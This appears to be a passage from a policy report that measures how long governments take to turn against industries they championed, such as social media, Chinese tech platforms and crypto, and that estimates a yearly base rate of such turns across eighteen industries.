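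Congress has moved more slowly. In late June the House passed a package of child safety bills by 267 to 117, but left out a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from their design. Senators call that duty essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Neither the House package nor the Senate bill had become law by early December.

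### The First Amendment

A US version of Australia's law would face a constitutional challenge that Australia's government hardly had to consider. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, ruling that children have free speech rights. In 2024 it added that platforms also exercise free speech rights when they choose which posts to show. More than a dozen states have passed laws on minors' access to social media, and NetChoice, a trade group for the platforms, has challenged them. Federal judges have struck down several, including some that required parental permission.

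The Supreme Court has recently given states more room to require age checks online. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, though pornography is speech that states may keep from minors. That August it let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while a legal challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

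Australia's constitution protects speech only through an implied freedom of political communication. Reddit used that freedom to challenge the country's social media age limit in December 2025, and the law was still in force a year later.

These obstacles help explain why American restrictions have come through settlements. A company can agree to a time limit that a court might not let Congress impose. As with tobacco, though, the limit binds only the companies that sign the settlement.

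### Is the evidence of harm strong?

Researchers disagree about how social media affects adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) influenced Australian politicians, argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt replies that averaging over all screen time, including television, hides a stronger link between social media and poor well-being among girls who use it heavily.

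Surveys of this kind cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. A 2022 study by the economist Luca Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different dates between 2004 and 2006. It found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. This is the best evidence that social media causes harm, but it concerns college students and a much simpler version of Facebook. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, while the Surgeon General warned that nobody could call it safe for them.

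The Australian ban can't show how using social media less would affect teenagers, because it has barely changed how much they use it.

### The two clocks

In the United States, the first clock starts in February 1996, with Section 230. Australia championed the industry much less, and the best starting date there is January 2000, when a federal law stopped states from holding internet hosts liable for material they did not know about. Even that law contained rules against offensive content. The fairest start for the second clock in both countries is September 2021, when evidence from inside the largest company became public.

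| Decision that counts as the turn | First clock | Second clock |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: age limit, November 2024 | 24 years 10 months | 3 years 2 months |
| US: forced sale of TikTok, April 2024 | 28 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months |
| US: Meta's settlement with the states, August 2026 | 30 years 6 months | 4 years 11 months |
| US: no national turn by December 2026 | 30 years 10 months so far | 5 years 3 months so far |

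The last row is the best reading for the United States. The TikTok law was about Chinese ownership, and TikTok's American competitors stood to gain from it. The Meta settlement restricts the company more than anything Congress has passed, but, like the tobacco settlement of 1998, it does not count as a national decision because state officials negotiated it.

When the second clock starts depends heavily on how one judges the disputed evidence. Someone who thinks the Surgeon General's warning of May 2023 was the first strong public evidence would put the Australian figure at eighteen months. Someone persuaded by Orben and Przybylski would say the clock has not started and Australia acted on public alarm alone.

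## When those in power change their minds: crypto and China's technology firms

American social media companies have kept their legal protection partly because so many people would have to agree to remove it. Governments can act much faster when fewer people have to agree. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In January 2025 a new American president reversed federal policy on cryptocurrencies, digital tokens that people can trade without a bank, three days after taking office. Researchers had learned nothing new about either industry in the weeks before. Policy changed in China because its leaders changed their minds, and in the United States because voters had elected a different president.

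### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy becomes harder to change as more people must consent and as their preferences move further apart. In the United States, even a bill with majority support in both chambers usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In China, the Communist Party's leaders direct the legislature, the ministries and the courts, so a company that displeases them has no independent branch of government to appeal to.

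Tsebelis also argued that a deadlocked legislature gives agencies and judges more freedom, because lawmakers can't agree to overrule them. American crypto policy before 2025 fits this well. Congress had passed no major law on crypto, so a company's legal position depended mostly on who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments.

### Ant Group, November 2020

China's internet companies grew with official help. Censors blocked Facebook and Google, leaving the home market to Chinese firms, and in March 2015 Premier Li Keqiang announced an "Internet Plus" plan to spread their services through the economy. One of the most successful companies was Ant Group, whose payment app had about a billion users. The online retailer Alibaba owned a third of Ant, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, controlled it.

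Ant also arranged loans, which totaled about 2.1 trillion yuan (roughly $300 billion) by June 2020. Banks and investors had put up about 98 percent of the money and bore most of the losses if borrowers failed to pay, while Ant earned fees. Ant planned to raise more than $34 billion on the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges at a valuation of over $310 billion.

In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. On October 31 a committee led by Vice Premier Liu He announced that all financial activity, including that of technology companies, must be regulated. On November 2 four agencies summoned Ma and Ant's managers, and regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to put up at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On November 3 the Shanghai exchange suspended its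 half of the share sale, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half. Alibaba's shares fell 8 percent in New York that day, reducing its market value by more than $60 billion.

The speech that popular accounts blame for the halt may well have decided its timing, and the Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally ordered the halt. But officials can hardly have drafted the lending rules in nine days, and a lender that keeps the fees and passes on the risk would worry regulators anywhere. The government was unusual in acting after investors had already ordered the shares.

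### From one company to an industry

Within a week the market regulator published draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms. The final version, issued on February 7, 2021, restricted, among other things, the common practice of forcing merchants to sell on only one platform. In April the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, for that practice.

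Didi, a taxi-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the internet regulator opened a security review of its data, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange the following year, after its shares had fallen more than 80 percent from their offering price.

Tutoring companies lost even more. On March 6, 2021, Xi told delegates at an annual political meeting that disorder in private tutoring was a stubborn social problem. Officials worried that the cost of lessons discouraged couples from having children. In May Xi chaired the meeting that approved new rules, which the government published on July 24. Companies that taught school subjects had to become nonprofits. They could no longer raise money on stock exchanges or teach those subjects on weekends or during school holidays. When a draft leaked on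 July 23, shares of two large tutoring companies, TAL Education and New Oriental, fell 71 percent and 54 percent in one day. New Oriental later dismissed 60,000 people.

The table measures the time from the first clear official signal to the first binding act.

| Target | First official signal | Binding act | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didi | Security review, July 2, 2021 | App removed from stores, July 4 | 2 |
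| Ant Group | Liu's committee, October 31, 2020 | Share sale halted, November 3 | 3 |
| Online games | State newspaper calls games "spiritual opium", August 3, 2021 | Minors limited to three hours in a normal week, August 30 | 27 |
| Cryptocurrency | Liu's committee promises a crackdown, May 21, 2021 | All trading declared illegal, September 24 | 126 |
| Tutoring | Xi's remark, March 6, 2021 | For-profit teaching of school subjects ended, July 24 | 140 |
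| Alibaba | Draft antitrust guidelines, November 10, 2020 | Fine, April 10, 2021 | 151 |

Even the slowest of these took five months. An investor who sold at the first signal would usually have avoided most of the loss. But official complaints are common in China and many lead to nothing, so the table makes the signals look more reliable than they were.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains the pattern in *High Wire* (2024). Chinese agencies are lenient while the leadership favors an industry, because an official who interferes with growth takes a career risk. Once the top leaders show displeasure, leniency becomes the risk, and agencies compete to be strict. Few people can tell the leaders that the agencies have gone too far until the economic damage is obvious.

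### How far Beijing's favor has returned

Alibaba lost about four fifths of its market value between October 2020 and October 2022. The crackdown was one cause, along with lockdowns, new competitors and the American threat to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges. In December 2022, with the economy weak, the Party promised at its annual economic conference to support internet platforms. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan (almost $1 billion) and indicated that they had finished with it. A share buyback that month valued Ant at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

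On February 17, 2025, Xi hosted a meeting of private business leaders, and Ma sat in the front row. In April the legislature passed a law to promote the private sector. Alibaba's shares rose strongly that year but stayed well below their peak.

The government did not restore everything. Five years after the halt, Ant still had not gone public. The order against for-profit tutoring remains, although officials have enforced it less strictly. New Oriental has recovered by selling food on livestreams and teaching subjects outside the school curriculum. Two 2021 laws on data security and personal information also outlasted the campaign, and in January 2026 regulators opened an antitrust investigation into the travel platform Trip.com. The companies are back in favor, but under tighter supervision than before.

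### Crypto outside the United States

Beijing never championed cryptocurrency, so its bans were not a reversal. In September 2017 seven agencies banned companies from raising money by selling new tokens, and local officials forced the exchanges to close within weeks. Mining, in which computers compete to add entries to a cryptocurrency's ledger and earn new coins, continued because some provinces welcomed miners as buyers of surplus electricity. China still had almost half of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2021. The government drove out most of it that summer, then declared all crypto transactions illegal in September. Some miners carried on in secret, and by early 2022 China's share had climbed back to about a fifth.

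India tried something similar in April 2018, when its central bank ordered banks to stop serving crypto companies. The companies sued, and in March 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate.

El Salvador's government embraced bitcoin and later retreated. In June 2021 the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, made bitcoin legal tender within hours of receiving the bill, so shops had to accept it. Few Salvadorans used it. In December 2024 the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend the country $1.4 billion on condition that it scaled back the policy, and on January 29, 2025, the legislature voted 55 to 2 to make acceptance voluntary.

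### The United States, from tolerance to lawsuits

American officials mostly tolerated crypto in its first decade. The legal dispute was about whether tokens were securities, which are investments that must be registered with the SEC. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Bitcoin has no company behind it, so officials agreed that it was not a security. But many other tokens had founders who promised to raise the tokens' value. If those tokens were securities, the exchanges that listed them were breaking the law.

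The SEC had already sued some token sellers during President Trump's first term, including the payments company Ripple in December 2020. Gary Gensler, whom President Biden appointed to lead the agency in 2021, believed that most tokens were securities.

The collapse of FTX then drew attention to the critics' concerns. FTX was one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major political donor who often visited Congress. The company had secretly lent customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

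Banking regulators warned banks about crypto in January 2023. Almost seven months after FTX's bankruptcy, the SEC sued Binance, the largest exchange, on June 5 and Coinbase, the largest American one, on June 6. The agency could move that quickly because Gensler had settled on the legal theory before FTX failed and did not need Congress to agree. Congress held hearings on FTX but passed no legislation in response.

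Judges slowed the SEC. In July 2023 a federal court ruled that Ripple had not sold securities when it sold tokens through public exchanges. In August an appeals court found that the SEC had no good reason for rejecting a bitcoin fund, and the agency approved several such funds in January 2024. Coinbase, unlike Ant, could keep operating while it fought the SEC's lawsuit.

### Three days in January 2025

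Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but at a bitcoin conference in July 2024 he promised to fire Gensler on the first day of a new term. That September, his family announced its own crypto business. Industry campaign groups spent heavily that year, mostly on races for Congress.

Gensler left on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. On January 23 Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to support the growth of digital assets. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on February 27 and its case against Binance in May.

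Congress then wrote part of the new policy into law. Stablecoins are tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and to publish their reserves every month. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it. The industry had asked for the law because banks and shops are more willing to use a product with a clear legal status.

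The US government began championing crypto in January 2025. It had only tolerated the industry before the lawsuits of 2023, so those lawsuits were not a turn by the definition used here.

### The market structure bill

The industry wanted a second, larger law, the Clarity Act, to settle which tokens are securities. The House passed a version in July 2025. The bill would have given most oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency than the SEC. Critics saw this as a way for the industry to escape scrutiny, which its executives deny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

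On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the Clarity Act, short of the 60 votes needed. Every Democrat and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The vote took nothing away from the industry, so it was not a turn against it either.

EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) gives January 3, 2027, as the deadline for the act's current text. Joseph Chalom, named in the title, runs the crypto company Sharplink.

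The agencies can still help without Congress. In August 2026 the SEC proposed two registration exemptions for token issuers and a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a token would not count as a security (Randall, *Atkins*, 2026). But a later administration could change such rules, which makes it hard for a bank to decide how much to invest (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously*, 2026).

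### What the campaign money achieved

The crypto industry spent roughly $200 million on the 2026 elections and about half a billion dollars over two election cycles, according to Reuters (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) counts only political action committees, which collect and spend campaign money, and reports that they spent more than $170 million of about $260 million available. The largest is Fairshake, whose backers include Coinbase and Ripple.

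Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the group's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

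Ohio is the closest thing to a repeated test of the crypto industry's election spending. In 2024 the industry spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, and he lost. In 2026 it spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won comfortably. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, while 2026 was a very good year for Democrats everywhere. The national swing explains both results at least as well as the money does.

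The industry's campaign money may have influenced sitting lawmakers more than voters. Lang and Price report that the industry helped elect dozens of friendly members in 2024, who later came together to pass the stablecoin law. White argues that much of the industry's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of its spending. Yet no Democrat voted for the Clarity Act, even with an election seven weeks away. Roberts (2026) reports in *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return* that traditional banks helped block that bill. Campaign money probably helps an industry most when no other rich industry opposes it.

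The crypto industry's campaign spending can also backfire. Some progressive candidates won Democratic primaries in 2026 after attacking their opponents' crypto ties. Groups funded by AI companies copied the method and also lost many of their competitive races.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known opponent, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and Brown will probably chair the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. Both could issue subpoenas and hold hearings, and Lang and Price expect investigations of the industry's ties to Trump. Roberts thinks companies that hold or want bank charters are the most exposed, since Warren and the traditional banks may unite against them. But Trump's appointees will keep running the financial agencies until his term ends, so Roberts expects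 mostly symbolic moves for the next year or two.

North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance in 2026, close to the sum missing at FTX, which also gives critics a new disaster to point to. But the head of the SEC in 2026 is a former adviser to the industry, while the head in 2022 was already looking for a reason to act.

Investors seemed to agree that little would happen soon. Bitcoin fell on election night, but by the next day it was up 3.1 percent, above $80,000.

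### Why officials can undo a lawsuit but not a law

A change of administration quickly ended a crypto accounting rule that majorities in Congress had failed to cancel. In March 2022, the SEC's staff issued a bulletin telling companies that held crypto for customers to record it as a liability on their own books, which made it very expensive for banks to offer the service. Both chambers of Congress voted to cancel the bulletin in May 2024, with support from both parties, but Biden vetoed the measure and neither chamber had the two-thirds majority to override him. The SEC withdrew the bulletin on January 23, 2025, three days after the new administration took office.

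Most of the 2023 campaign against crypto was similarly easy to reverse. An agency can drop its own lawsuit, and a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office. Formal regulations last longer because, to adopt or repeal one, an agency must publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will satisfy a court. If adopted, the SEC's August proposal would therefore protect the industry more firmly than the executive order does.

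The stablecoin law is even safer. Democrats would need two thirds of each chamber to repeal it over Trump's veto, so the earliest realistic date for a repeal is 2029. A hostile president could still appoint regulators who apply the law more strictly. The rules that protect the stablecoin law also hurt the industry, because they made it harder to pass the Clarity Act.

A law gives a policy little protection when the same people control every veto point. El Salvador wrote its support for bitcoin into law and abandoned the central part in one vote. China could withdraw its tutoring order as quickly as it issued it, but the leader who approved the order is still in power and would have to admit a mistake.

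The effects of a decision remain after a government reverses it. Xi's handshake with business leaders in 2025 did not revive Ant's share sale or restore the jobs lost at New Oriental. American crypto companies recovered faster partly because the courts let them stay in business until the government changed.

### The clocks in both directions

The best date for the Chinese government's turn against the country's platforms is February 2021, when it issued antitrust guidelines, because the earlier halt of Ant's share sale applied to only one company. The table also gives dates for the changes back toward support.

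| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China turns against its platforms | "Internet Plus", March 2015 | Antitrust guidelines, February 2021 | 5 years 11 months |
| China returns to supporting them | Antitrust guidelines, February 2021 | Xi's meeting, February 2025 | 4 years |
| El Salvador turns against bitcoin | Legal tender law, June 2021 | Amendment, January 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
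| US acts against crypto | FTX bankruptcy, November 2022 | Lawsuits, June 2023 | almost 7 months |
| US begins to champion crypto | Lawsuits, June 2023 | Executive order, January 2025 | 1 year 7 months |
| US support for crypto so far | Executive order, January 2025 | No turn by December 2026 | 1 year 10 months |

If China's return to supporting its technology firms were dated to the economic conference of December 2022, the interval would shorten to 1 year 10 months. The conference changed the official tone, but many investors did not believe the change until Ma reappeared beside Xi.

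The second clock gives no good figure for China. A rival accused Alibaba of locking in merchants as early as 2015, but a competitor's complaint is weak evidence, and nothing new about the practice came out before the government acted. For American crypto, the result depends on which failure counts as sufficient warning. If the count starts with the February 2014 collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, the lawsuits against Binance and Coinbase came after more than nine years instead of seven months.

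## How often it happens: estimating the base rate

The best-known reversals show how long a government takes to turn against an industry, but not how likely it is to do so, because they leave out the industries that governments championed and never turned against.

This is selection bias, since industries entered the sample because governments turned against them. Calculating a true rate would also require the industries that stayed in favor, and nobody keeps a list of those. A forecaster can instead borrow a rate from government programs and agencies, which researchers have counted in full, or assemble a set of industries that deliberately includes some that stayed in favor.

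### How long programs and agencies last

*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) followed 2,059 federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. It found that Congress often ended or restructured programs, although many people assume they last forever. Congress was most likely to make these changes when its party makeup differed sharply from that of the Congress that had created the program.

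*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) covers 398 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies and agencies meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 227 of them, or 57 percent. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,299 years, so the average chance of termination was about 3.6 percent a year, or about 7 percent over two years and 16 percent over five.

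The risk of closure changed with an agency's age. Carpenter and Lewis model a politician who does not know whether a new agency is any good and learns mainly from rare, bad events such as scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, so the politician waits for several failures before acting. The risk therefore starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls, because the worst agencies have gone and the rest have built up a decent record. The data fit that shape, although the peak comes at about year five in the raw figures and about year twelve in what they call their best estimate.

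The risk of closure was also over 60 percent higher when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and about as much higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Going from full control by one party to full control by the other multiplied the risk by a further factor of about three. Agencies were less likely to be closed when budget deficits were large, contrary to the usual belief that governments close agencies to save money. The finding on unified control is the weakest of these, because it lost statistical significance when Carpenter and Lewis measured politicians' preferences directly instead of by party.

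Closing an agency is probably easier than ending support for an industry. When governments close an agency, they often move its work elsewhere, so its clients may lose little. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programs would continue even if Congress abolished the department. An industry also has employees and shareholders who will fight to keep its support. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling than as an estimate.

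### A hundred years from warning to ban

Other studies measure delay instead of frequency. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked specialists on 14 hazards to date the first warnings and trace how officials responded. According to the report, a century passed between British factory inspectors' warning about asbestos in 1898 and the government's decision to ban white asbestos. The 2013 sequel adds leaded petrol, which experts warned against in 1925 and governments began to phase out only in the 1970s. In 1956, officials in Minamata, Japan, identified a disease caused by a factory's mercury waste, but the pollution continued until 1968.

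These delays look longer than most of the figures on the second clock because they are measured from the first credible warning rather than from strong public evidence. For asbestos, the two starting points are 66 years apart.

The agency acknowledges that its collection also has a selection problem, because most of its cases are "false negatives", real hazards that officials neglected. To balance them, two contributors examined 88 supposed false alarms, in which governments had allegedly regulated a harmless product. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms, among them the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. The other 84 included real risks, unsettled disputes and alarms that never led to regulation. The ratio of 4 to 88 describes how often a complaint about overregulation held up. It can't show how often warnings prove false, because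 nobody counted the warnings that officials ignored and that came to nothing.

### Collections of restrained technologies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a large gain from a technology because of harm to others, and finds them by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot produce a base rate because the project does not record technologies that nobody resisted. It has investigated only three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, from airships to fracking.

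Of the three technologies, only nuclear power had been championed by a government. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also raises a doubt about the group's own cases, since it is unclear who could have profited from the technologies. Cooling the climate might be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to any company that paid for it, so giving it up may have taken less restraint than that figure suggests.

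Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, chose cases in which protest might have stopped or slowed a technology, including nuclear weapons in Sweden, German nuclear power and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Harrison estimated how much protests had raised the chance of the outcome in each case. The ranges are wide, such as 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and each is based on a few hours of research. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, acknowledges both limits.

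Missing records can bias the estimate in the opposite direction from famous reversals. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate restraint because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Its examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began. Maas has a working list of about 160 candidates, many of them not yet analyzed. This bias mainly affects projects that governments dropped at an early stage, because the end of an industry with factories and customers is harder to miss.

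### American industries that kept their favor

A fairer sample would include industries that governments championed for a long time without turning against them. Four American industries mostly fit, but three of them had an episode that a stricter observer might call a turn.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave airlines protected routes and fares. Congress removed that protection in 1978, against the wishes of most large airlines, but kept paying for airports, air traffic control and research. If the count started in 1925, with the first private airmail contracts, it would include an earlier setback. President Roosevelt canceled the private airmail contracts in February 1934 over suspicions of collusion. He restored private service within months, after the army pilots who had taken over had a series of fatal crashes.

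Oil and gas producers got one of their most valuable tax breaks in 1926, when Congress let them deduct 27.5 percent of the gross income from a well. In 1975 it took the deduction away from the biggest companies but kept it for smaller ones. Other tax breaks and federal leasing of land for drilling survived.

From about 1962 the Air Force and NASA bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, at prices no private customer would pay. In October 2022 the US government barred American companies from selling their most advanced chips to China. Some of them lost a large market, but Congress had voted $39 billion in grants for chip factories two months earlier.

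Genetically modified (GM) crops are the clearest case of the US government continuing to support an industry it championed. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to regulate the crops. When Vermont required labels on food that contained them, Congress overrode the state in 2016 with a milder national rule.

### The same crops in Europe

Europe also championed GM crops at first. The European Community began funding biotechnology research in 1982, and by the late 1990s it had approved several crops over the objections of some member governments. According to Harrison, opinion then changed, mostly between 1996 and 1999, after events that had little to do with GM crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef, after years of official assurances that it was safe, and in 1997 scientists presented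 Dolly, a cloned sheep. Campaigners then directed the resulting distrust at companies, especially Monsanto, which spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals of GM crops until the European Union had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The European Commission could have tried to override them but did not, so approvals stopped for about five years. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Approvals later resumed, but farmers in the region grow only one GM crop, which makes up about 0.05 percent of the world total.

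The companies, the seeds and most of the scientific evidence were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. The main differences were trust in food regulators and the number of governments that could say no. Veto points worked against the industry here because each new crop needed a separate decision. The second clock arguably never started for GM crops, since large scientific reviews have found no greater risk in eating approved ones than in eating ordinary crops.

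### Diesel cars in Britain

Diesel engines burn less fuel than petrol engines and so emit less carbon dioxide, but they give off more nitrogen oxides and, without filters, more soot. European governments that wanted to cut carbon emissions favored diesel. From March 2001 Britain taxed new cars by their carbon emissions, and diesel's share of sales rose from about one in seven in 2000 to about half by 2012.

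In June 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. In November 2017 the British government announced a higher first-year tax on new diesel cars that failed a stricter test on real roads. November 2017 is the best date for the British turn against diesel, 16 years and 8 months after the favorable tax began and 5 years and 5 months after the cancer finding. The new tax was small, a few hundred pounds for most buyers, but it reversed the policy that had built the market. Diesel sales were already falling by then.

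### Eighteen industries

The table combines these six industries with twelve familiar ones. Durations are rounded to whole years and run to December 2026 for industries that governments have not turned against.

| Industry | Championing began | Turn | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | 1963, federal program | 1971, funding refused | 8 |
| US nuclear power | 1953, "Atoms for Peace" | 1974, sponsor abolished | 21 |
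| German nuclear power | 1955, atomic ministry | 2002, phase-out law | 47 |
| US tobacco | 1933, price support | 2004, price support ended | 71 |
| US asbestos | about 1940, military purchases | 1989, phase-out ordered | 49 |
| Canadian asbestos | 1984, export promotion | 2012, backing ended | 28 |
| US opioids | 1995, OxyContin approved | 2014, hydrocodone rules | 19 |
| Chinese internet platforms | 2015, "Internet Plus" | 2021, antitrust guidelines | 6 |
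| Bitcoin in El Salvador | 2021, legal tender | 2025, acceptance made voluntary | 4 |
| Social media in Australia | 2000, liability shield | 2024, age limit | 25 |
| GM crops in the European Union | 1982, research program | 1999, approvals blocked | 17 |
| Diesel cars in Britain | 2001, favorable tax | 2017, tax increase announced | 17 |
| US social media | 1996, Section 230 | none | 31 |
| US crypto | 2025, executive order | none | 2 |
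| US civil aviation | 1938, protected routes | none | 88 |
| US semiconductors | about 1962, military purchases | none | 64 |
| US oil and gas | 1926, tax deduction | none | 101 |
| US GM crops | 1986, light regulation | none | 40 |

Half of the twelve industries that fell out of favor did so within about 20 years. The times ranged from 4 to 71 years, so the midpoint is of little use for any one industry.

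### From a count to a chance

Each year in which a government champions an industry and has not yet turned against it counts as one industry-year. If *k* turns occur in *T* industry-years, the estimated hazard rate is *r = k/T*. If that rate is constant, the chance of no turn within *t* years is exp(−*rt*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*rt*).

If there were 10 turns in 400 industry-years (invented numbers), the rate would be 2.5 percent a year. The chance of a turn would then be about 5 percent within two years and 12 percent within five. When the chance is small, doubling the period almost doubles it, but it can never exceed 100 percent.

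The table has 12 turns in 638 industry-years, or 1.9 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a turn is 3.7 percent within two years, 9 percent within five and 17 percent within ten. The annual rate is about half the rate at which the US government terminated agencies.

Twelve turns is a small count, and luck could easily have made it eight or sixteen. By the standard method for counts of rare events, true rates of about 1 to 3.3 percent a year could plausibly have produced 12 turns. The chance of a turn within five years is then between 5 and 15 percent.

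That range allows for luck but not for how the industries were chosen, which matters more. Most of the turns are in the table because they are famous, and four of the industries without one are there because they survived. Adding ten more industries that each kept government support for sixty years would halve the rate to just under 1 percent. They would not be hard to find, since American farming and home building would both qualify with little dispute. The table also leaves out industries that lost support so early that hardly anyone remembers them, and including those would raise the rate.

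All seven foreign cases in the table ended with the government turning against the industry. They cover only 144 industry-years, which would imply a rate of nearly 5 percent a year. That figure is not credible, because the table has no foreign industry that kept its government's favor. The eleven American industries are better balanced, with five turns in 494 industry-years, or 1 percent a year.

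### What counts as a turn

The rate also depends on how harsh a decision must be to count as a government turning against an industry. Four of the tests below repeat the calculation with a different definition or set of industries.

| What is counted | Turns | Industry-years | Rate per year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns as defined here | 12 | 638 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
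| The same, plus partial losses in aviation, oil and chips | 15 | 534 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| Binding restrictions and bans only | 10 | 659 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Bans and phase-outs only | 3 | 777 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| American industries only | 5 | 494 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The second row counts the setbacks of 1978, 1975 and 2022 as turns. This raises the estimate by adding turns and by removing the years after each one from the total, because the rate covers only the first turn.

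The row for binding restrictions leaves out the supersonic airliner and El Salvador's bitcoin, which lost support without facing a new restriction. It also uses later dates for four industries: 1977 for nuclear power in the United States, when President Carter deferred reprocessing; 2009 for American tobacco; 2018 for Canadian asbestos, when Canada banned it; and 2024 for British diesel cars, when carmakers had to begin selling a rising share of electric vehicles.

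Governments clearly decided to ban or phase out only three of the industries, German nuclear power and the two asbestos industries. Such decisions happen about once in 260 industry-years, while serious losses of support of any kind happen about once in 36. A forecaster who calls a turn "unlikely" may therefore agree about the evidence with one who calls it "quite possible", if the first means a ban or phase-out and the second means any serious loss of support.

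### Industries that have not fallen yet

Six of the eighteen cases had no turn by December 2026, and statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out is a mistake, because the twelve finished cases alone give 12 turns in 312 years, a rate of 3.8 percent a year and a five-year chance of 17.5 percent, about double the proper estimate. It is also a mistake to count industries instead of years and report that governments turned against 12 of 18, or two thirds. That would give American crypto, with less than two years of support, the same weight as oil and gas, with a century.

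Dividing by industry-years handles both problems but assumes the risk stays the same as an industry ages. The table allows a rough check of this.

| Years since championing began | Turns | Industry-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 3 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 10 to 30 | 6 | 227 | 2.6% |
| More than 30 | 3 | 251 | 1.2% |

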